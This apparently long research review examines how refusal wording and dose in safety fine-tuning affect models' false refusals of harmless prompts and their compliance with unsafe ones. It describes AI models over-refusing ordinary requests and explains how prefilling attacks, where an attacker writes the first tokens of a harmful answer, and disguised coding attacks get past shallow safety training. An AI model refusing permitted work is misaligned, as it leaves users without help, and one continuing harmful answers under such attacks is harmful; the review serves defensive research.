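Llama benefited from varied refusal statements without becoming less safe on AdvBench. Mistral answered more harmless prompts but also helped with ten times as many unsafe requests, and Gemma became less safe without becoming more helpful on XSTest. No model did as well on XSTest as it had with rationales alone. Varying the refusal statement is therefore a poor substitute for removing it, perhaps because 15 sentences that all decline are still easy to recognise as a group.

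The most direct test concerns five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". Kim and Kim chose 256 unsafe requests so that about 51 contained each word. In one version of the data, only the responses to requests with "drug" in them opened with a refusal statement, and the rest were plain rationales. Four other versions did the same for the other words. Kim and Kim then tested every model on 50 harmless requests for each word. Averaging over the five versions gives the following shares of harmless requests answered:

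| Model | No refusal statements in training | Requests with the targeted word | Requests with the other four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 61% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 44% | 53% |

In all four models, the refusal statement hurt answers to harmless requests more when those requests shared a word with the refused ones. The individual results are noisy. Llama's drop for "kill", from 82% to 76%, amounts to only three requests, and its answers about money fell from 60% to 42% even when the statement was attached to a different word. The averages are much more reliable, but they can't show whether the models reacted to the word itself or to its usual subject, because harmless requests containing "drug" are mostly about drugs. Either way, developers have a reason to choose harmless training examples that contain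 the words found in the unsafe ones.

The effect also appears without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim prompted untuned base models with five example exchanges, three of which contained safety replies. Llama answered 52% of XSTest's harmless prompts when those replies contained a statement and a rationale, and 81% when they contained only the rationale.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, had used the same tendency on purpose by putting a special token before every refusal in the training data and another before every ordinary answer. The model quickly learned to produce the refusal token before refusing, and to refuse whenever the token was there. A developer can then make the model stricter or more lenient without retraining it, by changing how probable the token must be before the model uses it. This supports the idea that a fixed opening becomes tied to refusing. But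 Jain and colleagues also found that the tokens made the model better at telling when to refuse, so a fixed opening isn't harmful in every setting. Their data differed from Kim and Kim's in that ordinary answers also had a fixed opening, and most of the refusals concerned problems other than safety, such as incomplete questions.

### Earlier work on the first few words

Two groups had already studied the opening words of refusals in 2024, but they were worried about attacks rather than false refusals.

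Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which they first posted in June 2024, found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They took harmful answers to 330 requests and measured, at each token, how far a safety-trained model's predictions differed from those of its base model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

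The KL divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model continued it in much the same way as the base model.

The opening words of a refusal can be enough to make a model without safety training look safe. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had learned in pre-training that people who start to refuse usually go on refusing. Safety training can therefore achieve a low loss just by making such openings more likely.

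The weakness is easy to see if $h$ is a harmful answer and $h_1$ is its first token:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a harmful answer improbable by making its first few words improbable, even if the model would almost certainly complete the answer once it had begun. An attacker who can write those first words for the model bypasses this protection. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42% of the time, rising to 57% with 40 tokens.

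They proposed training on "safety recovery examples", in which the reply starts with part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. The model learns only the refusal, because the harmful part doesn't count towards the loss. They trained the model further on a set of ordinary answers and 256 safety examples, using a harmful opening in the safety examples half the time. The same attacks then worked less than 5% of the time. Ability scores hardly changed, and the AlpacaEval win rate fell by about two points. The main experiments did not measure false refusals.

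*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, calls the same problem "refusal position bias". Under six kinds of attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced 480 replies with a refusal word such as "sorry", and in all but two the word came within the first five tokens. The researchers argue that a model that decides this early has only the request to judge. Some attacks hide the harmful request inside a programming task, so the danger becomes obvious only after the model has started writing.

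Their method, decoupled refusal training, adds two things to ordinary safety tuning. One is a harmful opening of random length before the safe response, much like Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. The other trains the model to say "sorry" at every point of a harmful answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

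Here $r$ is the safe response and $k$ is the random length of the harmful opening. The model can learn to stop at 200 different points in a 200-token harmful answer.

On Llama-3-70B, the method cut the average success rate of the six attacks from 70.6% to 8.8%, with almost no loss of general helpfulness. Most of the improvement against the programming attack came from the second part, teaching the model to say "sorry" at every point. The attack worked 88% of the time when the model was trained with only the harmful openings, and 21.5% of the time after adding the second part.

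The training also raised false refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data brought the rate back to 18.0%, while attack success rose only to 13.2%. The improvement would probably be smaller in real use, because the model was tested on the remaining XSTest prompts, which closely resemble the ones it had trained on.

Later work has mostly tried to spread safety training over more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages by preference optimisation. Compared with ordinary DPO, this made unsafe text about three times less favoured in total across the reply's tokens, and the effect lasted well past the opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to the way models stay consistent with what they have already written. It concludes that training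 should teach models to recover throughout a reply, not just to start with a refusal.

### Where the advice agrees and conflicts

Both lines of work identify a problem with safety data in which every refusal starts with the same few words. A model trained on such data commits to refusing or complying too early and on too little information. It can then refuse a harmless question because of one word, or continue with a harmful answer once an attacker has got it past the first few words.

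Decoupled refusal training teaches the model to apologise at every position, while Kim and Kim remove the refusal statement. Their account would predict the jump in false refusals to 64% under decoupled training, since that method ties one word to unsafe content far more strongly than ordinary training does. But nobody has shown that a rationale-only model can withstand the attack Qi and colleagues studied, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Kim and Kim did test four sets of harder unsafe requests, many of them phrased to get round a model's training. Llama's average harmful compliance was 20% with rationales only, 21% with statements and rationales, and 25% with statements only. These results are reassuring about disguised requests, but they don't cover Qi and colleagues' attack.

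The way Kim and Kim generated the replies may also be a weakness. They always took the model's most likely next token, whereas products often pick at random among likely tokens. Qi and colleagues point out that random choice can lead a model away from its usual refusal opening and into a harmful answer. Rationale-only models spread their probability over more openings. This is harmless if all those openings begin a warning, but the experiments don't test whether they do.

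The two approaches could be combined in recovery examples that break off from a harmful answer into a request-specific rationale instead of an apology. Until somebody tries this, a developer who lets users control the start of the reply has good reason to keep recovery examples and add harmless prompts to limit the loss of helpfulness. A developer who doesn't allow users that control can give more weight to avoiding false refusals.

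### How much safety the rationale costs

Removing the statement raised Llama's harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct from 2% to 6%, a difference of only four replies. The rise looks more real across all four main models combined, with 18 harmful replies out of 400 for rationales only, compared with 7 for statements and rationales. Request-specific rationales, which were best at preventing false refusals, led to 24 harmful replies.

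However, much of this rise depends on the judge. When GPT-5.1 graded the replies, it marked 4 as harmful for rationales only, 2 for statements and rationales, and 6 for request-specific rationales. A reply that discusses a crime without declining to help may be harder to classify, and the original judge's instructions counted even an indirect attempt to provide the information as compliance. Kim and Kim looked through the replies marked as harmful and found no special type of failure in the rationale-only models.

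More safety data also narrowed the gap. Kim and Kim repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples:

| Safety examples | Llama on XSTest: statement only | Llama on XSTest: statement and rationale | Llama on XSTest: rationale only | Harmful replies out of 400: statement and rationale | Harmful replies out of 400: rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 7 | 18 |
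| 512 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 13 | 34 |
| 1,024 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 11 | 19 |
| 2,048 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 9 | 11 |

With 2,048 examples, the difference in harmful replies had almost disappeared, but Llama still answered twice as many harmless prompts when trained on rationales only. Bare refusal statements did steadily worse as their number grew. The rationale-only advantage is less stable in some models, since Qwen's XSTest figure fell from 65% to 54% over the same range.

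The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. Kim and Kim report no repeated training runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Their strict judge for harmless prompts also counts any reply with a disclaimer as a refusal, even if the reply goes on to help, so models trained to apologise are especially likely to lose points. They compared the judge with human readers only on replies from the rationale-only model, so it isn't clear how many of the other models' supposed refusals contained useful answers.

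Some of the benefit may also come from accidentally correcting bad training examples. In one request in the safety data, a user asks what would happen if they put a fork in a microwave for five minutes. The standard response is a refusal followed by an explanation that the metal can cause sparks, burns or a fire, which is what the user wanted to know. Removing the refusal statement leaves a correct answer, while training on the original response teaches the model to refuse a sensible question. Counting such requests among the 256 would be easy and would show how much they matter.

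All of these models went straight from pre-training to fine-tuning on a small dataset, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Meta's finished version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of XSTest's harmless prompts and helped with 4% of MaliciousInstruct's requests, slightly better on both than the Kim and Kim version that answered the most harmless prompts. Careful wording is therefore an easy way to improve a small training run, but a company with much more data and several training stages may gain less from it.

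### Whether a warning is clear enough

Some refusals give a reason without stating that the model won't help. This hardly matters when a user asks about counterfeiting, because "that is illegal" is a clear enough answer. It matters more when someone with a good reason asks about an ambiguous subject. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose and gets only a warning may not know whether the model has declined or misunderstood, and may keep rephrasing the question.

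Current models are rarely that indirect. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models phrase refusals, found that the models declined explicitly in 90% of cases and gave an explanation before refusing in only about 3%. Kim and Kim did not ask users how they understood the replies, and Zheng and colleagues surveyed opinions about refusals but compared other kinds of reply.

Putting the refusal statement last would keep the answer clear, but in Kim and Kim's tests it lost part of the benefit. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) got much better results from a similar format in *Think Before Refusal*. They fine-tuned 15 pre-trained models on 1,800 general examples and 200 safety examples, each of the latter with a short reflection on the request before a standard refusal. Training with reflections written by GPT-4 raised the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that Llama-2-70B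 answered from 64% to 96%, while its harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct stayed at 1%.

The reflections in the training data always led to a refusal, yet the models learned to answer harmless requests after reflecting on them. Asked how to kill a Python process, a smaller Llama-2 model first noted that this was a programming operation and then gave the command. When trained with reflections in only half of the safety examples, it warned against killing the process and then offered vague advice. Si and colleagues identified false refusals partly by searching for stock phrases, and they used different models from Kim and Kim, so their 96% isn't directly comparable with Kim and Kim's 60% for a statement at the end. Still, a model that describes the request before judging it can base its decision on more than an alarming word.

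A general instruction to think doesn't have the same effect. When Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts, the models trained on refusal statements still refused about as many harmless prompts as before. The reasoning apparently has to be in the training responses.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) takes this further for attacks that unfold over several messages. The model starts each reply with an assessment of the request and an explicit decision, which determines the rest of the reply. The safety training mostly affects this assessment and decision, rather than an apology as in ordinary safety training.

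## How many refusals to add

The number of refusals in the training data matters, as does their wording. In the experiment by Kim and Kim, Llama refused more harmless prompts as the number of bare refusal statements grew. When researchers discuss how many refusals to add, they usually quote figures from the 2023 experiment by Bianchi and colleagues.

### From 100 to 2,000 safety examples

Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 questions from a public Anthropic dataset in which paid workers had tried to provoke a model. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe reply, usually a refusal. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The researchers added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general ones and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mix. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training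 only a small set of extra weights.

Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. To compare different numbers of safety examples, they trained a small model to score each reply's harmfulness from 0 to 4. The average score began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. OpenAI's moderation tool showed the same pattern, and the other two models behaved similarly.

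Answer quality hardly changed. The AlpacaEval column shows how often ChatGPT preferred LLaMA 7B's answer to an older OpenAI model's, and the other three columns are ability benchmarks.

| Safety examples added | Share of all examples | AlpacaEval | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30.2 | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 31.2 | 76.9 | 34.2 | 79.7 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 31.8 | 77.2 | 34.6 | 79.7 |
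| 500 | 2.4% | 34.2 | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 30.8 | 77.2 | 35.2 | 79.3 |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 33.5 | 77.3 | 34.6 | 79.8 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 33.0 | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 |

The AlpacaEval figures are based on 300 requests, so each has a margin of error of about five points, and the peak at 500 is probably due to chance.

False refusals rose as the number of safety examples increased. Trained with 2,000 of them, LLaMA 7B gave over-cautious replies to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. A developer who looked only at the benchmark results in the table would have missed this, because ordinary benchmarks contain few safe requests that look unsafe.

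The model that scored harm was trained only on conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, and it rated even good answers to ordinary requests as harmful. It might have given refusals lower harm scores simply because they contain less. Bianchi and colleagues trained a second version with 2,000 helpful conversations added. This version no longer rated good answers to ordinary requests as harmful, and its scores still showed the same decline in harm.

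Bianchi and colleagues also looked at Guanaco, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on part of the Open Assistant conversations. It gave only 24 unsafe replies out of 50, even though the dataset wasn't designed to teach safety. They concluded that the conversations must include some safety data. A developer who adds 500 refusals to a general dataset may therefore be training on many more.

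The form of the training requests also mattered. Models trained on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on the same questions rewritten as instructions. A half-and-half mix worked about as well as instructions alone. Even the model without safety training usually gave a safe answer when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but it would write an argument for the same claim on request. It is worth checking whether the existing refusals cover the ways users phrase requests before adding more.

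### Where the 3% and 5% figures come from

Bianchi and colleagues write in their abstract that "just 3% safety examples" can substantially improve safety. They didn't test 3% itself, and the nearest amounts they tested were 500 examples (2.4%) and 1,000 (4.8%). Three percent of 20,000 is 600, which fits the abstract's "a few hundred demonstrations". The figure is a fair summary of the range that worked, but no measurement showed it to be the best amount.

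Lu and colleagues cite the same paper for a different claim, that about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. The 5% matches adding 1,000 refusals, but the 95% doesn't appear in the text of the original paper. Its main safety results are average harm scores, which can't be converted into a share of safe responses. Lu and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence for the effect of adding 5% refusals, and the smallest of their three models fell well short of 95%.

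Bianchi and colleagues always used 20,000 general examples, so their results can't show whether what matters is the number of refusals or their share of the training data. Someone with two million general examples would need 60,000 refusals to reach 3%, but perhaps only a thousand if the number is what matters.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, gives some evidence that the proportions of the training mix affect false refusals. Its developers expanded their set of harmful prompts from 50 to 465, which gave them 1,539 refusals, but left the number of general examples unchanged. General data therefore fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and false refusals nearly doubled. Adding general examples to restore the old proportion removed most of the problem. The model still refused some well-meaning requests, such as how to help a friend in crisis,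 until the developers also added more examples of helpful answers about crises. These tests used only 16 unsafe and 34 harmless prompts.

The developers then varied the share of general data in the mix and tested the results on about 200 prompts of each kind. Safety held steady up to 30% general data and weakened from 40% on. False refusals fell until general data reached 50%, then rose at 60%. That rise is hard to explain and may be noise.

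### Share of examples and share of tokens

Refusals are usually shorter than ordinary answers, so they make up a smaller share of the tokens than of the examples. Suppose a training set has 600 refusals of 60 tokens each and 20,000 answers of 250 tokens each:

$$\text{share of examples} = \frac{600}{20{,}600} \approx 2.9\%$$

$$\text{share of tokens} = \frac{600 \times 60}{600 \times 60 + 20{,}000 \times 250} = \frac{36{,}000}{5{,}036{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

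The share of examples that are refusals predicts how readily the model will start to refuse better than the share of tokens does. The first few tokens usually determine whether a response is a refusal, and every response has one first token, however long it is. If training gives every token equal weight, refusals supply 2.9% of the training signal about how to begin a response.

The share of tokens is the better measure of the refusals' influence on qualities that run through a whole response, such as style or reasoning. Refusals make up only 0.7% of the tokens, so the model learns very little directly from them about writing long answers. Even that figure probably overstates their influence, because the end of a stock refusal is easy to predict and adds almost nothing to the loss.

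The training software can change these weights. Some programs average the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so each token in a 60-token refusal has a weight of 1/60 and each token in a 250-token answer has a weight of 1/250. The refusals' share of the weight on first tokens is then

$$\frac{600/60}{600/60 + 20{,}000/250} = \frac{10}{90} \approx 11\%$$

The same data now gives refusals almost four times as much influence over how the model begins its responses, so a developer who copies a 3% recipe should also copy the way the loss is averaged.

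The share of examples and the share of tokens can differ much more for reasoning models, whose answers may run to thousands of tokens. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open reasoning model, measures its whole SFT mix by the number of tokens that count towards the loss. The mix has about 10 billion of these tokens in roughly 10 million examples, or about 1,000 per example. If the safety responses are shorter than this, they make up a larger share of the examples than their published share of the tokens.

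### What developers of open models have published

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta published an early test of how the amount of safety data affects a model. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples and added between none and all of about 100,000 safety samples, so safety data made up at most about 10% of the mix. With more safety data, the average safety score improved greatly and the average helpfulness score stayed level. Meta thought helpfulness stayed level because the model already had so much helpfulness data.

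False refusals still increased. When trained on all the safety data, the model refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests and a much larger share of 210 prompts that Meta had designed to look unsafe, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, which is for a sweet. At most, safety data made up a similar share of Bianchi and colleagues' training data, and at that level their LLaMA mishandled more than half of the safe prompts that looked unsafe. The two studies used different prompts and training methods, but both show that false refusals can rise while a helpfulness score stays flat.

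More recent reports give exact counts. *Olmo 3* (2025), about a family of fully open models, lists the number of prompts from every dataset. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), about a family of Portuguese models, lists the number of tokens for SFT and the number of pairs for the preference stage. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Model | Stage | Safety share | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|
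| Olmo 3 Think 7B | SFT | 4.0% | Prompts |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | SFT | 3.8% | Prompts |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT | 5.1% | Prompts |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Preference optimisation | 10.3% | Prompts |
| Tucano 2 Instruct | SFT | No separate safety category | Tokens |
| Tucano 2 Instruct | Preference optimisation | 29.1% labelled harmful | Pairs |

The Olmo shares are close to the familiar 3% to 5%, but they count every prompt from three safety datasets, including harmless ones, so the share of actual refusals is lower. Tucano's developers appear to have left most of the safety training to the preference stage, so its SFT mix is a poor example for a developer who plans to stop after SFT.

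Similar shares of safety prompts can lead to very different safety scores. After SFT, the two Olmo 3 Think models scored about 65 on the developers' combined safety measure, while the Instruct models scored 89.5 and 92.1. The extra percentage point of safety prompts in the Instruct data can hardly explain that gap. The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer. The Instruct models started from the Think models after SFT, then went through a second round on responses without written reasoning, so they trained on safety data twice. Longer reinforcement learning later raised the 32B Think model's score from 68.8 to 83.6.

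The Olmo team also tested how safety data affects other abilities, adding up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time to a base mix of 100,000. In the experiment for Instruct models, safety data lowered the average benchmark score from 29.0 to 27.0, the worst result of any category. The score on a coding test fell from 23.2 to 14.0. But in the experiment for Think models, safety data raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9.

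The coding score may have fallen because coding made up less of the training mix, rather than because of the refusals themselves. Adding examples of precise instruction-following also lowered the score, to 14.6. The safety share in these tests could have been as high as half, ten times the 5% the team finally used. The results are a reason to measure coding and reasoning after adding safety data, but they don't show that a 5% share does any damage.

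### Whether smaller models need a larger share

Meta's next report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), found that its 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70B model. Lu and colleagues' results fit this, since the same 1,000 refusals protected a 1.5B model less well than 7B and 8B models.

The Olmo results don't show the same pattern. The 7B and 32B Think models had almost the same share of safety prompts and almost the same safety score after SFT, 65.8 and 64.8. But the team didn't vary the share of safety prompts, so the smaller model might still have gained more from a larger share. Bianchi and colleagues found similar patterns at 7B and 13B but didn't study how the amount of safety data needed changes with model size.

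A smaller model probably does need a larger share of refusals in its training data. It may also wrongly refuse more harmless prompts as a result, as the Manacá developers found with their one-billion-parameter model, so a developer can't safely raise the share without also testing the model on harmless prompts.

### Setting a limit for every request

A fixed share treats all refusals alike, although a model may learn to refuse some requests almost at once and others only after many examples. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, replaced the share with limits on the probability of a refusal $r$:

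$$\pi_\theta(r \mid x) \ge \varepsilon_U \ \text{ for every unsafe request } x$$

$$\pi_\theta(r \mid x) \le \varepsilon_H \ \text{ for every harmless request } x$$

Within these limits, training keeps the model as close as possible to a helpful reference model on harmless requests.

To enforce the limits, the method gives each example its own weight $\lambda_i$ and adjusts it during training. For an unsafe request, a simplified version of the update is

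$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,(\varepsilon_U - \pi_\theta(r \mid x_i))\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the limit is 0.9 and the model refuses a request with probability 0.3. The weight on that example grows, so training pushes harder on it. Once the probability passes 0.9, the weight shrinks and training can concentrate on other requests.

Earlier methods instead set a minimum for the average refusal rate across unsafe requests. A model can meet a 90% average by always refusing nine out of ten requests and always answering the tenth, which might be the most dangerous.

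Hounie and colleagues tested their method on a 7B Llama model with 1,000 long Alpaca examples and 12,000 examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The model refused every unsafe test prompt, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell by 5%. With a limit on the average instead, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. Their method also made the largest violations of the limits much smaller. Among the worst 5% of test examples, the average violation was 0.09, compared with 0.31 with a limit on the average.

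The experiment doesn't show whether the method avoids refusing harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Its harmless requests came from Alpaca, which has few prompts like that, and the researchers didn't report results on XSTest. Strict limits also make labelling errors more harmful. If the unsafe set includes a sensible question about forks in microwaves, training will keep adjusting the model until it refuses to answer. A relaxed version, which lets some examples miss their limits with a penalty, reduced helpfulness less but had a lower refusal rate.

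The developer still has to choose $\varepsilon_U$ and $\varepsilon_H$, but a minimum refusal probability is much easier to relate to a safety policy than a percentage of training examples.

### Changing the order of training

Developers can also train on refusals in a separate stage. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse unsafe requests and to decline questions they couldn't answer, such as a question about a person who doesn't exist. They call the second kind of training knowledge tuning, although it teaches the model to admit ignorance rather than teaching it new facts. They ran the two kinds of training in both orders on three finished assistants, and also trained on a shuffled mix of the two datasets.

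| Model and test | Original | Knowledge, then safety | Safety, then knowledge | Shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: MMLU | 62.9 | 61.8 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3-8B: GSM8K | 65.5 | 66.6 | 35.3 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3-8B: XSTest safe prompts refused | 26.4 | 15.2 | 74.8 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU | 69.0 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: GSM8K | 62.6 | 70.1 | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: XSTest safe prompts refused | 35.3 | 18.2 | 65.8 | 22.4 |
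| Gemma-2-9B: MMLU | 71.2 | 69.6 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B: GSM8K | 47.6 | 51.8 | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B: XSTest safe prompts refused | 82.8 | 32.4 | 84.2 | 35.8 |

Safety tuning before knowledge tuning reduced ability more in all three models and led to far more false refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that starting with safety tuning makes the model less likely to respond at all, and that later knowledge tuning can't undo this.

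Their other results point to a simpler explanation. Llama refused only 12.4% of XSTest's safe prompts after safety tuning alone, but 59.6% after knowledge tuning alone. The safety stage used data from *FalseReject* (2025), a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, made to reduce false refusals. Training on this data last would naturally correct the excessive refusals that knowledge tuning causes. A safety stage made up of plain refusals might have the opposite effect.

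Some of the measurements are also odd. The original Llama refused only 21% of AdvBench's blunt demands, although it refused every unsafe XSTest prompt and safety-trained models usually refuse nearly all of AdvBench's demands. Each kind of tuning alone lowered Llama's GSM8K score by at least 15 points, yet doing both in the better order slightly raised it. The differences between the orders are large and consistent enough that order is worth testing, but the study doesn't support a general rule that safety training should come last.

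### Raising the dose in steps

Since no published percentage carries over reliably to another model, a developer has to find the dose by experiment:

1. Choose the base model, general data, refusal wording and method of averaging the loss, and keep them fixed. Search the general data for refusals that are already there.
2. Train one model with no added refusals, then others with, say, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. Train at least two with different random seeds at the most promising doses.
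3. Measure harmful compliance and false refusals for each model, using both look-alike prompts and ordinary requests. Check coding and reasoning too.
4. Plot harmful compliance against false refusals, and discard any dose that another dose beats on both.
5. Choose among the remaining doses, and test the choice on prompts that played no part in the search.

Plotting both errors matters because a model can do very well on one and unacceptably badly on the other. When Son and colleagues put safety tuning first, Llama refused 95% of AdvBench's requests, more than any other version, but it also refused three quarters of XSTest's safe prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) plots harmful compliance against false refusals to compare mixes of training data.

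Small amounts of safety data are also worth testing, because adding more doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into mathematics training for two finished assistants. Safety got worse as the share of examples from BeaverTails rose, perhaps because many of them were poor. A few examples from another dataset, Aegis, made the assistants much safer, but adding more sometimes made attacks succeed more often.

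If the mix will also include harmless look-alike prompts, the developer should vary the number of safety examples and the number of look-alikes together. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) first narrowed the size of the safety set to between 1,000 and 1,400 examples, then combined three sizes in that range with five sizes of look-alike set. Of the 15 mixes, the one with 1,200 examples of each kind gave the best balance.

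Several doses usually look reasonable on the plot, and the choice among them depends on how much worse a harmful reply is than a false refusal. The table below shows made-up results for 10,000 requests, 1% of which are unsafe. The last two columns total the errors, counting each harmful reply as 20 false refusals in one column and 100 in the other.

| Refusals added | Harmful replies | False refusals | Total cost, harmful reply = 20 | Total cost, harmful reply = 100 |
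|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 810 | 4,010 |
| 250 | 10 | 20 | 220 | 1,020 |
| 500 | 5 | 30 | 130 | 530 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 59 | 139 | 459 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 198 | 258 | 498 |

The best number of refusals to add is 500 if a harmful reply is 20 times as bad as a false refusal, and 1,000 if it is 100 times as bad. A homework helper and a chemistry assistant built on the same model could therefore need different numbers of refusals.

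## Adding harmless examples that resemble unsafe ones

Changing the number of refusals in the training data mostly reduces either false refusals or unsafe answers while increasing the other. Adding harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, paired with helpful answers, can remove many false refusals with a smaller loss of safety, because the training data then includes alarming words in requests that the model should fulfil. How well this works depends on how closely the harmless requests match the unsafe ones and on how the answers are written.

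### Why ordinary harmless data isn't enough

Few of the harmless general examples in a typical training mix look dangerous, so a word such as "kill" predicts a refusal almost perfectly.

Suppose $u$ unsafe training requests and $h$ harmless ones contain a certain word. A model that looked only at that word would minimise its loss by refusing with probability

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{u}{u+h}$$

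Suppose a word appears in 40 unsafe training requests and 5 harmless ones, so 89% of the requests containing it are unsafe. Doubling the general data might add 5 more harmless requests with the word, which would only lower the share to 80%. Adding 80 harmless requests written to include the word would lower it to 32%. The word would then be a poor predictor of whether a request is unsafe, and the model could reduce its loss by using other features of the request.

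In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on refusals alone. The resulting model refused 65.6% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. When they added ordinary Alpaca examples to the training data, the figure rose to 72.7%. The rise could be chance variation between training runs, but the general data clearly didn't reduce refusals of harmless prompts.

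General data can still make a model refuse less often overall, as it did for Manacá, but it can't correct an association with a phrase that isn't in the data.

### Refusal triggers

The harmless parts of an unsafe request can become associated with refusing too. In March 2026, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, called these parts refusal triggers and extracted them from unsafe training requests in three steps:

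1. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in the request. If a user wants help with a fake testimonial video, these include making a video and endorsing a product.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the request, changing only what it must to remove the harm.
3. The researchers send the rewritten request to GPT-4o as an ordinary prompt. If it doesn't answer, they try again with a different random seed.

A request about breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents became a request about opening the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then reworded each trigger in three versions, each further from the original. The closest version kept all the content, the next dropped one element, and the furthest could drop several. The furthest version of the filing cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely in an office.

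The team tested these requests on a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had already been removed. The last column shows the results of training on refusals and harmless data together, with the refusals weighted at 0.2.

| Harmless test request | Refused before training | After training on refusals alone | After training on the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
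| One element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

False refusals fell with distance from the training requests, but the model trained on the mix still refused almost half of the vaguest versions.

Xue and colleagues found the same pattern in the internal states of Llama 2 when they trained it on refusals. They compared its states for triggers and for ordinary user requests using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The ordinary requests that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the ones it answered were.

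To correct the problem, the researchers used the triggers themselves as harmless training requests and paired them with helpful answers. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca:

| Test | Llama 3: before | Llama 3: Alpaca | Llama 3: triggers | Qwen2.5: before | Qwen2.5: Alpaca | Qwen2.5: triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 3.3% | 43.3% | 15.0% |
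| School mathematics refused (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| Look-alike prompts refused (OR-Bench hard) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 10.4% | 99.6% | 51.6% |
| Unsafe requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 90.7% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

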